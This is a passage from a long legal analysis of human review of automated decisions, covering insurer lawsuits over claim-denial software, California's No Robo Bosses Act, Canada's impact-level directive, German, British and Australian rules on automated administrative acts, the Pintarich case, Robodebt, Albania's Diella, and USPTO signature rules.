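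Cigna has replied that the software checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that the check does not deny anyone care because it runs after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay for a test she has already had. Cigna could better argue that a doctor who read every file would have rejected the same claims. That may be true of many simple mismatches, but it would not show that anyone had conducted the review the law requires.

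If the reported figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the four state laws would treat this practice differently. In that time, a doctor cannot review and consider a patient's history, as California's SB 1120 now requires, or exercise independent medical judgment, as Arizona requires. In Colorado, the doctor's click would count as approval but hardly as the required review. In Georgia, Cigna could at least argue that a clinical peer had participated.

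Judge Dale Drozd has rejected some of the claims, and no court has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. The report filed in May 2025 named six plaintiffs, but only two remained when the parties signed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their class certification brief, which argues that they may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

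The UnitedHealth dispute is about whether a prediction replaced the doctor's decision. The families of two deceased patients brought the case in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health programme mainly for older people. The families allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to override physicians and refuse post-hospital care, such as time in a nursing facility.

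The company denies this. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The spokesperson described it as a guide for providers and families to what help a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores. In both cases, whether the argument holds depends on how often staff departed from the output and what happened to them when they did.

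The Minnesota court will treat the question as one of contract law. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but kept those based on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. If a program made those decisions, the company may have broken a promise to its members, regardless of what any statute on AI requires.

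In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, but may withhold the source code. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind it, in 2019. naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived along with its software, so the figure cannot show which of them caused the increase.

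The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

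Most of the new state laws would not have helped these patients. As RISE Health explains, state insurance statutes generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, which follows federal rules. Since 2024 those rules have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a clinician review refusals.

### Why the bar runs one way

When her Georgia bill was before the governor, Kirkpatrick said of insurers and AI, "They can use it all they want to approve medical claims." Representative Sheila Lieder, a sponsor of the Colorado law, also distinguished approvals from refusals in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*. Faster approvals help patients, and letting software approve requests gives clinicians more time for the doubtful ones.

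If software wrongly refuses a treatment, the patient can go without it while the insurer keeps the money. If it wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays, so the insurer already has a reason to make approvals accurate. A legal bar makes most sense where the company that runs the software can profit from its errors.

Wrongful approvals also do harm. Unnecessary surgery can injure a patient, and payments for useless or fraudulent treatment raise everyone's premiums. These mistakes are harder to discover than wrongful refusals, because patients can appeal a refusal but hardly anyone appeals an approval. Supporters of reserving only refusals for clinicians can reply that an insurer's approval only releases money. The patient's own doctor has already recommended the operation, and the patient still has to agree to it. The operation therefore depends on two human decisions as well as the software's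 approval, although neither offers much protection if the doctor is dishonest or profits from operating.

Barring software only from refusing requests also changes which requests clinicians see. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests and its software approves 8,000, clinicians review the other 2,000 knowing that the software had approved none of them. They may start to treat the lack of an approval as a recommendation to refuse. Insurers can reduce this risk by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling reviewers which ones they are, but none of the four laws requires this.

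The rule works less well when there is a fixed amount to hand out. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid under a similar rule: software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has tested the model on a synthetic population and has not yet trained it on real data. If an agency has money for 500 households and works down the software's list, the 501st household goes without help even though the software has rejected nobody. To prevent this, reviewers would have to be willing to reorder the queue. A health insurer has no such cut-off, so it can approve one request without refusing another.

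### Prescriptions and clinical judgment

Utah's 2026 insurance law requires insurers, from January 2027, to base refusals on a reviewer's independent medical judgment. In January 2026, however, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

The announced terms limited the system to renewing common medicines for chronic conditions, and excluded pain medicines and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone in that class. These safeguards focus on approvals because a wrongful approval is more dangerous here than a wrongful refusal. If the system renews a blood pressure drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, she may keep taking it. The insurer's system approved treatment that a doctor had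 just recommended, whereas a renewal may rest on a recommendation that is a year old.

If every renewal requires a doctor, a patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine. Reviewing the first 250 renewals is a compromise that can reveal common errors, but a dangerous drug combination that occurs once in 2,000 renewals would probably not appear among them.

California is stricter about treatment. PYMNTS reports that the state's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. As described, the ban covers decisions to treat as well as decisions not to. A clinic could let AI suggest prescription renewals, but a system that renewed prescriptions without a professional considering them would probably violate the law.

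## Dismissal and discipline in California: the No Robo Bosses Act

California's No Robo Bosses Act, Senate Bill 947, allows employers to use software to help them dismiss or discipline someone, but not as the only basis for doing so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Like the rule for health insurers, it restricts only decisions that go against the person, so an employer may still let a program choose who gets a bonus. It also does not cover a refused promotion or a cut in shifts unless the employer imposes them as discipline. The act does not define "disciplinary", so workers and employers may well disagree about whether a cut in shifts counts.

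The act applies to automated decision systems, which the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) defines as systems that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. The definition excludes databases and calculators. A list of clock-in times therefore falls outside the act, but a program that turns the list into a risk score is probably covered. It is less clear whether the act covers a simple counter that flags anyone with eight absences.

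### Relying solely and relying primarily

An employer may not "rely solely" on such a system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. The rule resembles the European test of whether a decision is solely automated, but the act does not say how much a person must do before the employer is no longer relying solely on the system.

When an employer "primarily relies" on a system's output, it must also direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information. Under the act, this other information can include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. An employer that treats a score as one minor factor among several does not have this duty.

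Corroborating a dismissal requires more than approving it. A manager can approve a dismissal without opening the file, but to corroborate it she has to find something that supports it, and she may find nothing. Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) advises employers that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the statute. The act does not use that term, but a manager who approves a dismissal without looking at anything does not seem to have corroborated it.

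If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. The reviewer's finding excludes the output even if her own boss disagrees. The employer may still dismiss the employee on other evidence, for example if a supervisor saw him stealing.

The act does not specify who the reviewer should be. European regulators expect a reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the result, but a California employer could apparently give the task to a junior clerk who would hesitate to contradict the system.

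Until it was amended on 21 August 2026, the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The amendments replaced this with corroboration and allowed the reviewer to work from the system's own data. Publicity from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also changed. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* promised "independent verification", but *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, issued on 31 August, omitted the word "independent".

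### An attendance system recommends dismissal

Suppose a warehouse uses a program that scores each employee's attendance and predicts who will keep missing shifts. The program gives a packer 91 out of 100, citing nine unexcused absences and four late arrivals in three months, and recommends dismissal. The warehouse normally acts on scores above 85, so it primarily relies on them.

His manager should begin with the records behind the score. She compares the nine absences with the schedule and the leave requests, and finds that two were sick days he had reported properly but someone had entered under the wrong code. She then finds that three of the late arrivals fall in a week when the badge reader at his entrance was broken, and his supervisor remembers him being at his bench on time.

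The score is now inaccurate, and the warehouse may not use it. If California law protected those two sick days, using the score could also break a separate clause of the act, which bars employers from using these systems to violate employment law. The act does not stop the warehouse from dismissing him for the remaining seven absences and one late arrival, but the manager would have to decide, without the score, whether they justify dismissal under the warehouse's usual policy.

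The manager could not satisfy the act by simply reading the score and clicking "confirm", or by checking only that the program had added up the points correctly. She also could not ask a second AI system to verify the first system's output, because the act requires a human to corroborate it. She should look for support for the decision before telling the packer that he has lost his job, because the notice he receives then must state that a person has already reviewed the decision.

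Comparing the score with the badge records alone would probably comply, because the act accepts the data that produced the output. But the badge records contain the same error as the score, so the comparison would confirm three late arrivals that never happened. An independent investigation would have been more likely to reach the supervisor. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says employers will need to review evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. Doing so is sensible, but the act provides only that supporting information "may include" them.

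The act does not require the warehouse to keep a record of the review, but keeping one would be wise. A useful file would contain the score and its stated reasons, the records the manager opened, the errors she found, any explanation the packer gave, and her conclusion, with her name and a date before the dismissal. If she had agreed with the program, the file would need to identify the records that persuaded her, because a note reading "reviewed and confirmed" would not show that she had done anything.

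### When does an employer "primarily rely" on a score?

The duty to corroborate depends on the phrase "primarily relies," which the act does not define. Crowell & Moring expects its meaning to be the main dispute in early litigation, and no regulator has yet explained when an employer meets that standard.

"Primarily" has several plausible readings. A warehouse might weight the score at 40% and two supervisors' ratings at 30% each, making the score the largest single factor but less than half of the total. Or the program might only flag the packer, after which a manager investigates for a week and decides for herself. She could say that she relied primarily on her own investigation, and he could reply that nobody would have investigated him without the program. A court could ask whether the employer would have dismissed him had the score been normal, but the act does not require that test.

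The duty is also partly circular. A manager who reads the personnel file and interviews witnesses can claim to have relied mainly on those, in which case the employer never had to corroborate the output or tell the employee about it. This may be acceptable if she really did the work, since the employee got the review the act is meant to secure. But an employer could describe a routine glance at the file in the same way.

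The act deals with this partly by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the act. The warehouse would struggle to prove the first if it had dismissed 48 of the last 50 people who scored above 85 and had no notes on any of them. The legislature added this clause in August, in the same amendments that weakened the review.

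The clause has a drafting flaw. It shifts the burden when an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the amendments removed deactivation (closing a gig worker's account) from the rest of the act. An employer might argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases. A court would probably reject that argument, because the same sentence of the clause later refers to a "disciplinary or termination decision".

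### What the employee learns and who can enforce the act

An employer that primarily relied on a system must give the employee written notice when it tells him the decision. The notice must stand alone, be in plain language, and state that the employer primarily relied on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also give a contact for questions, explain his right to information about his data, and state that the employer may not retaliate against him for using his rights. The contact need not be the person who did the review. California's insurance law is stricter and requires insurers to name the professional responsible for a refusal.

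An employee who asks receives a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data that the system used. The packer might learn from this that his sick days were miscoded. The July version of the bill would have given him a copy of twelve months of data, the system's output, the corroborating evidence and the name of the product. The final act gives him no right to any of these, so he may know that someone corroborated the score but not how.

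Employees cannot sue under the act themselves. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law mentions reinstatement as a possible remedy. According to the National Law Review, employees may try to bring claims under the Private Attorneys General Act, a state law that lets them pursue labour code violations on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

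Enforcement will be expensive. The Labor Commissioner's office told legislators that it might receive as many as 4,000 complaints a year, and that investigating 285 more cases annually would cost about $5.1 million, or nearly $18,000 a case. The office made these estimates when the bill still covered independent contractors, so the number of complaints may be lower. Even so, the office will probably investigate only a fraction of the complaints it receives. Employees who never receive a notice may also not know they have grounds to complain.

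### From SB 7 to SB 947

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed the legislature in September 2025 and would have regulated far more. It would have required employers to tell workers and job applicants about automated systems, notifying workers before the systems were used, and restricted the use of customer ratings. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In the veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he agreed that these systems could harm workers but criticised "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools. He also thought customer ratings could help employers reward good staff. According to a Senate analysis, he wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations on automated decisions worked first. None of these objections concerned having a person check a dismissal.

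SB 947 dropped the advance notices, but it too began as a broad bill. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes a version that required an independent investigation whenever a system "assists" in a dismissal. That version also banned predictions of workers' behaviour, limited the use of personal data to set pay, covered independent contractors and let workers sue. All of these provisions were gone by the end of August, when the Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 and the Senate passed it 28 to 10.

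Independent contractors were the largest group to lose protection, so drivers like those who took Uber to court in Amsterdam would get nothing from the act unless they were employees. Uber and Lyft had argued that Proposition 22, a measure approved by voters, already gave drivers a way to appeal against deactivation, and that a 2025 law let drivers bargain over it. A union contract can also waive the act if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from "algorithmic management". The act also exempts systems that employers need to meet certain federal requirements on aircraft development or defence. The act does cover public employers.

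The act may not cover the case the Senate committee used to explain it. A man named Diallo arrived at work and found that his entry pass had stopped working. The company's systems then locked him out one by one, and security escorted him from the building. His former manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, and the system had ended it automatically. The company took three weeks to find out why. But a program that acts on an expired contract may not involve scoring or statistical modelling, and the act excludes "identity and access management tools", which would probably include whatever disabled his pass.

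A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that dismissals based solely on software were a concern, but said the bill was not tailored to them. It predicted high compliance costs, lawsuits against even the smallest businesses, and less investment in tools that could reduce bias. It had complained earlier that, because of the word "assists", the bill would treat a system that contributed 1% to a decision like one that contributed 99%. The change to "primarily relies" largely met this good objection but made the threshold vaguer. Cities and counties added that union contracts already let their staff appeal, although an appeal usually comes after the employee has lost the job.

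The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, answered that employers could keep their tools as long as people oversaw them. It cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. These decisions included pay rises as well as dismissals, so the survey does not show how often software has dismissed anyone. The cost to employers is also uncertain, but a company that already reads the file before dismissing someone would need to do little more than give the notice and keep better records.

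### Colorado's alternative

Colorado took a different approach in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which is separate from the state's health insurance law. It relies on notice and on human reconsideration after an adverse decision, so a dismissal could take effect first and a person would reconsider it only if the worker contested it. A California employer that relied primarily on a program would have to corroborate every dismissal before acting.

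This costs employers less. Colorado's law also covers more kinds of decisions, since the National Law Review lists the state among those that regulate consequential employment decisions such as hiring and promotion. Colorado lets workers ask for a second decision, while California's act gives them a contact who can answer questions but doesn't have to reconsider the decision.

The disadvantage is that the worker has no job while he waits. Diallo's company eventually corrected its mistake and let him return, but he had lost three weeks' pay. He felt his colleagues had become distant, and he later left for another job.

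## Government decisions: who is recorded as the decider

In government, who makes a decision affects whether it is valid, because statutes give powers to particular ministers, officials or authorities. Under the *Carltona* principle, civil servants can decide in their minister's name. A program is not a civil servant, so when one refuses a benefit or grants a permit, the law needs another way to connect the result with whoever holds the power.

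Canada's federal government grades its automated decision systems by impact and, in the higher grades, requires a person to make the final decision. Germany allows fully automated decisions only where the law leaves the official no choice. The United Kingdom and Australia allow a computer's output to count as the decision of a minister or senior official, who may never have seen it.

### Canada's impact levels

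The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration, issues Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to about 97 federal institutions. The board last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive sorts systems into four levels by impact, from Level I (little or none) to Level IV (very high). It requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV, as Mabkhout explains in *Directive* (2026).

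A department finds its system's level by filling in an online questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department manages that risk, worth up to 75. If the department scores at least 80% of the management points (60 or more), the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage, determines the level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

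Suppose a department builds a program to assess claims for a disability benefit, and the program scores 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the program at Level III, where an official must make the final decision on each claim. If the department also earns 60 management points, the tool deducts 13.5 from the 90. The score falls to 45% and the program drops to Level II, where it may decide claims by itself. The department could earn those management points by consulting the right people, protecting claimants' privacy and keeping audit trails. These are good practices, but none of them makes an official review a claimant's file, and the claimant still has as much to lose.

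The weighting also makes the level an imperfect measure of how a mistake would affect someone. Questions about the data carry up to 55 points and questions about the system's impact up to 52, while the type of decision accounts for only 8. A department that does not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option, which can lower the level. The department has to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. It scores its own answers, but it must publish the final result, which lets outsiders criticise them.

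An official who makes the final decision at Level III could still approve whatever the program recommends. The Government of Canada's consultation draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that, for decisions at the two higher levels, people should review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. It also proposed that departments document overrides and use them to find faults. These records would help show whether officials ever disagree with a program. Mabkhout criticizes the 2025 version for not addressing how to reduce automation bias where a system plays a large part in the decision.

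The directive covers much more than the decisions it reserves for people. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must comply even if an officer makes the final decision and the program only supplies a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file. Calling a program advisory therefore doesn't exempt it, whereas SCHUFA's credit scores came under Article 22 only because banks relied on them so heavily. According to the guide, the directive doesn't cover programs that apply fixed legal criteria without replacing anyone's judgment, such as one that rejects applicants under 18 where the regulations set that age limit. It also doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute excludes it, or to systems built before April 2020 unless a department has changed them significantly.

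It is less clear who decides at the lower levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defined an administrative decision as one made by "an authorized official" under powers conferred by Parliament or the Crown, but it also allowed decisions "without direct human involvement" at levels I and II. The directive cannot transfer an official's power to a program, because it is an internal government policy and only the law determines who holds a statutory power. Canada's immigration statute settles the question for its own field by expressly allowing ministers and officers to use automated systems to make decisions. Where a statute has no such provision, an applicant could argue that nobody with authority had decided her case.

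The 2023 version also required the head of the department to approve a Level III system before it could operate, and the Treasury Board to approve a Level IV system. This approval makes someone senior answerable for the system as a whole, but it cannot correct a mistake in an individual case.

Mabkhout points out that the directive also offers the people affected no concrete remedy of its own, although departments must tell them how they can challenge a decision. The Treasury Board can pressure a department through its funding, but that does not help a claimant whose case an official approved without reading. She would have to challenge the decision under ordinary administrative law, perhaps by arguing that the official had let the program's recommendation replace his own discretion. Mabkhout also found only 32 published impact assessments, while the government's AI register lists more than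 400 systems that 42 institutions are considering, developing or using. The gap suggests that the directive has had a limited effect so far, though it does not prove that departments are ignoring it, since many of those systems may fall outside its scope.

### Germany's limit on discretion

Programs that apply fixed legal criteria, which Canada's directive does not cover, are the main candidates for full automation in Germany. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act fully automatically if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for payment.

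Discretion means the law lets the authority choose between outcomes. The authority has a margin of assessment when it must apply a standard that calls for judgment and the courts largely defer to its conclusion, as they do with the marking of some examinations. The grant fund's director has discretion over the lease condition, so section 35a would not let a program decide whether to waive it, however minor the grant. A Canadian department would instead go by the whole system's score, and the program could decide if that score was Level II.

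The German rule suits decisions like charging the broadcasting fee. Most households owe a fixed monthly amount, and the agreement between the German states that governs the fee allows fully automated notices. Once the authority knows that a household exists and has not paid, it has little left to decide. But the facts may still be in dispute. A student may say that she moved out in March, but if she forgot to deregister, a program that relies on the address register will still treat her as living there.

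Section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act partly deals with this problem by requiring an authority that uses automatic means to take account of significant facts that the person has supplied and the automatic process would miss. Tax law has a practical version of this safeguard. The tax office may issue an assessment automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and a taxpayer can create that reason by writing an explanation in a designated field on the return. This lets her reach a person before the decision, when a mistake is much easier to correct, but only if she realises that her case is unusual.

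In Germany, a written administrative act normally carries the signature or name of the head of the authority or someone acting for them. Under section 37, an authority that used automatic equipment may leave both out, but the notice must still identify the authority. The authority is therefore the decider of record, and the person affected can challenge the notice without first finding out whether anyone read her file. Leaving out the name seems more honest than printing the name of an official who had nothing to do with the case, but it also means that no individual has to explain the decision when the person affected calls.

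The ban on automating discretion gives a legislature that wants cheaper administration a reason to replace a flexible rule with a fixed one, for example by abolishing the director's power to waive the lease condition. The program could then lawfully refuse the allotment society, which would lose the chance to explain about the flooded gardens. Whether this is a loss depends on how well officials had used their discretion. If they had granted waivers mainly to applicants they knew, a fixed rule might be fairer. Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, so a more specific law can depart from it.

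### How Britain and Australia attribute a computer's output

Britain has allowed computers to make social security decisions for more than 25 years. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a decision of the Secretary of State to be made by one of his officers or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The result stands as the Secretary of State's decision, so the section works like a deeming provision, although it does not use the word "deemed". It extends the idea behind *Carltona* from the minister's staff to their computers.

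Australia's wording is more explicit. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs under the Secretary's control to make decisions. A decision a program makes under this arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Many other federal Acts contain similar provisions, including the Migration Act 1958, which has one for the immigration minister. Neither the British section nor section 6A is limited to decisions without discretion, though other laws may restrict how agencies use them.

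The main advantage for the person affected is that she has a decision to appeal. If a computer program refuses someone a benefit in Britain, she can usually ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, as she could if an officer had refused her. The tribunal can look at the facts again and replace the decision. She does not have to prove how the program reached its result, which she would have little chance of doing. The department cannot reply that the computer was to blame and that the Secretary of State decided nothing.

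It is harder to say who answers for the result. The officer in the British section is responsible for the computer's operation, not for the merits of any one decision, and may be a technical manager who knows nothing about disability benefits. The Australian Secretary is accountable for thousands of decisions that no person has seen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" in which technical records can show that an AI agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for what it did. A deeming provision partly closes that gap by naming a responsible office in advance, but it does not show whether the Secretary's staff checked the program or which of them should have noticed a fault.

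Deeming also fits awkwardly with how courts review decisions. A judge may ask whether the decider considered irrelevant matters, closed her mind to an argument or was satisfied of a fact that the statute requires. In asking this, the judge assumes that somebody thought about the case. If the Act requires the Secretary to be satisfied that a claimant can work, a court can accept that the program's output counts as the Secretary's decision and still have trouble finding that the Secretary was satisfied. It might look instead at the program's rules and the evidence the program used. That would be sensible, but the phrase "is taken to be a decision" does not settle whether the court should do so.

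Under the Migration Act, if a program was not functioning correctly, the minister may replace its decision with one more favourable to the applicant. The minister therefore cannot use this power to take back a visa because of the department's own fault. However, a program can function as its designers intended and still apply the wrong rule.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did this on a very large scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared people's benefit records with their annual tax records and demanded repayment from those who appeared to have under-reported their income. Where it lacked details, it spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$12,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would give her about A$460 of income in every fortnight, including those when she claimed benefits,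 and create a debt she did not owe.

In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that a debt based on this method was invalid, and the Federal Court made a declaration by consent. A deeming provision can attribute such a demand to the Secretary but cannot supply the missing evidence. Blycha and colleagues cite the royal commission on the scheme, which reported in July 2023, as documenting a case of automated decision-making "producing harm at scale" without adequate legal control. People could seek review throughout, but many of the hundreds of thousands affected did not, because they assumed the government's figures were right or no longer had payslips from years before.

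### *Pintarich* and the letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of Australia's Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision when no deeming provision settled the matter. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014, after he had been in contact with the tax office, a tax officer entered information into a system that produced standard letters. The resulting letter said that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest, if he paid by the end of January.

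Mr Pintarich paid on time and believed he had settled the whole debt. The tax office later told him he still owed the interest. The Commissioner had a statutory power to remit interest (cancel all or part of it), and Mr Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to use that power. The tax office replied that the officer had never decided to remit anything.

Two of the judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with the tax office. They drew on earlier case law in which a decision normally requires both a conclusion that a person reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not considered whether to cancel the interest or concluded that he would. There was therefore no decision, and Mr Pintarich still owed the money. The majority thought such circumstances would be unusual.

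Their reasoning, like the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the autopen, treats the decision as coming before the document that records it. It also protects public money. Parliament gave the Commissioner the power to cancel interest so that someone would consider whether a taxpayer deserved the relief. If the wrong paragraph in a template could cancel a debt, a clerical error could grant relief that the statute leaves to the Commissioner's judgment.

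Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to reflect that "technology has altered how decisions are in fact made", and that some or all of the process can now take place without human thought. In his view, a court should look at what the agency did and how its communication would appear to the recipient. The tax office had sent a clear letter on a matter within its power. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could issue what appeared in every way to be a decision and later disown it because of what an officer had or had not been thinking.

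The dissent gives more weight to the citizen's position. Mr Pintarich could read the letter but could not know what the officer had been thinking, and the tax office controlled both the template and the checks on it. The majority's test also creates a problem for full automation. If a decision requires a mental process, a program that refuses a permit without human involvement may not have made a decision, and an applicant who challenges the refusal in court might find that there is nothing to review. The court did not decide this point in *Pintarich*, because an officer had prepared the letter and the argument was about what he meant by it. But the possibility makes deeming provisions more important, since under them a program's output counts as a decision even without the mental process the majority required.

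A court need not take the same approach for every purpose. It could treat an automated refusal as a decision, so that the applicant can challenge it, while still letting an agency correct an obvious mistake that favoured someone. The consequences of an error would then depend on who had relied on it and how reasonable that reliance was. This would be fairer to Mr Pintarich than considering only what the officer was thinking, but agencies would be less certain about when a letter binds them.

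The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused permission for a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stood. Pressure for reform came mainly from Robodebt. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it, and in November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework. The consultation did not change the test in *Pintarich*. Parliament has already passed a narrower reform, amendments to the Privacy Act that from 10 December 2026 require organisations, including federal agencies, to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions. This will help people find out that a program is involved, but it does not settle whether the program's output is a decision.

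### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania appeared to let an AI system make government decisions in place of people when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented one called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents through the government's online services portal. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, the competitions through which the state awards contracts, and make them free of corruption. On 18 September, parliament watched a video in which Diella's avatar defended the appointment.

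The president's decree appointed Rama as prime minister and made him responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. Despite its title, Diella did not become an office-holder in its own right. The British section on computers also makes a person responsible for the machine, but it expressly allows the computer to make the decision. The Albanian decree did not specify which decisions Diella could make.

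This leaves the signature with people. Albanian procurement law gives the power to award a contract to the public body that is buying, and a decree about the prime minister's responsibilities would not by itself transfer that power to a program. If Diella ranks five bids for a road and an official signs the award to the first, the official's institution is recorded as the decider. A losing bidder can challenge the institution's decision, but would also need to know how Diella produced the ranking. If officials always sign what Diella recommends, the recommendation is decisive, as SCHUFA's scores were.

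Under Article 103 of Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to serve in parliament, and Article 45 gives the right to stand for election to citizens who are at least 18. Diella meets neither the citizenship nor the age requirement. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. The government's best answer is that the decree appointed no minister except Rama and that "minister" is a political description of a software project. That answer weakens the constitutional objection, but it also implies that Diella holds no ministerial power.

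Diella's supporters can fairly argue that software does not take bribes and can apply the same criteria to every bidder. But people write those criteria, choose the data and maintain the system, and a corrupt official could influence any of these steps before the first bid arrives. At the launch, the government gave few details about who would check Diella's work. In December 2025, a court placed the director of the state agency that had developed Diella and her deputy under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The allegations did not concern Diella's own recommendations, but bidders would have to trust the people running that agency even if no official ever handled a bid. Early in 2026, the actress Anila Bisha, who had lent Diella her face and voice, went to court, arguing that she had agreed to appear as an assistant on the services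 portal and not as a minister.

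## Signatures only a person may give: patent filings, medicine batches and arbitral awards

Under Albanian procurement law, officials would still have to sign any contract that Diella recommended. Some other rules require more of the signer. A patent attorney who signs a filing vouches for its contents, a pharmacist who signs for a batch of medicine vouches that it is fit to sell, and an arbitrator who signs an award declares that she has decided the dispute. AI can do much of the work before any of them signs, and the signature doesn't show how much it did.

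### Patent filings

Applying for an American patent involves many papers, including the application, lists of earlier inventions and replies to the examiner's objections. The inventor or, more often, her attorney signs them and sends them to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Under federal regulations, whoever presents a paper certifies that its statements are true as far as she knows or believes. She also certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she considers the legal arguments tenable and the factual claims supported by evidence.

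The USPTO accepts a name typed between two forward slashes, such as /Maria Lund/, as a signature, but the signer has to enter it herself. According to Manatt's *New Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice Before USPTO*, neither another person nor an AI tool may enter it for her. This rule is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's 2005 opinion, which lets a president have someone else affix his signature, probably because a typed name has no handwriting to compare. If assistants and programs could enter it too, the name would be weak evidence of who had signed.

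In April 2024, the USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* applied the existing rules to AI without adding new ones. AI may draft papers, fill in forms and upload documents, but slides from a USPTO webinar confirm that it cannot sign for a natural person and that only natural persons can hold the accounts filers need. Practitioners have no general duty to disclose their use of AI, though ML Strategies advises them to do so if it is material to whether the invention qualifies for a patent.

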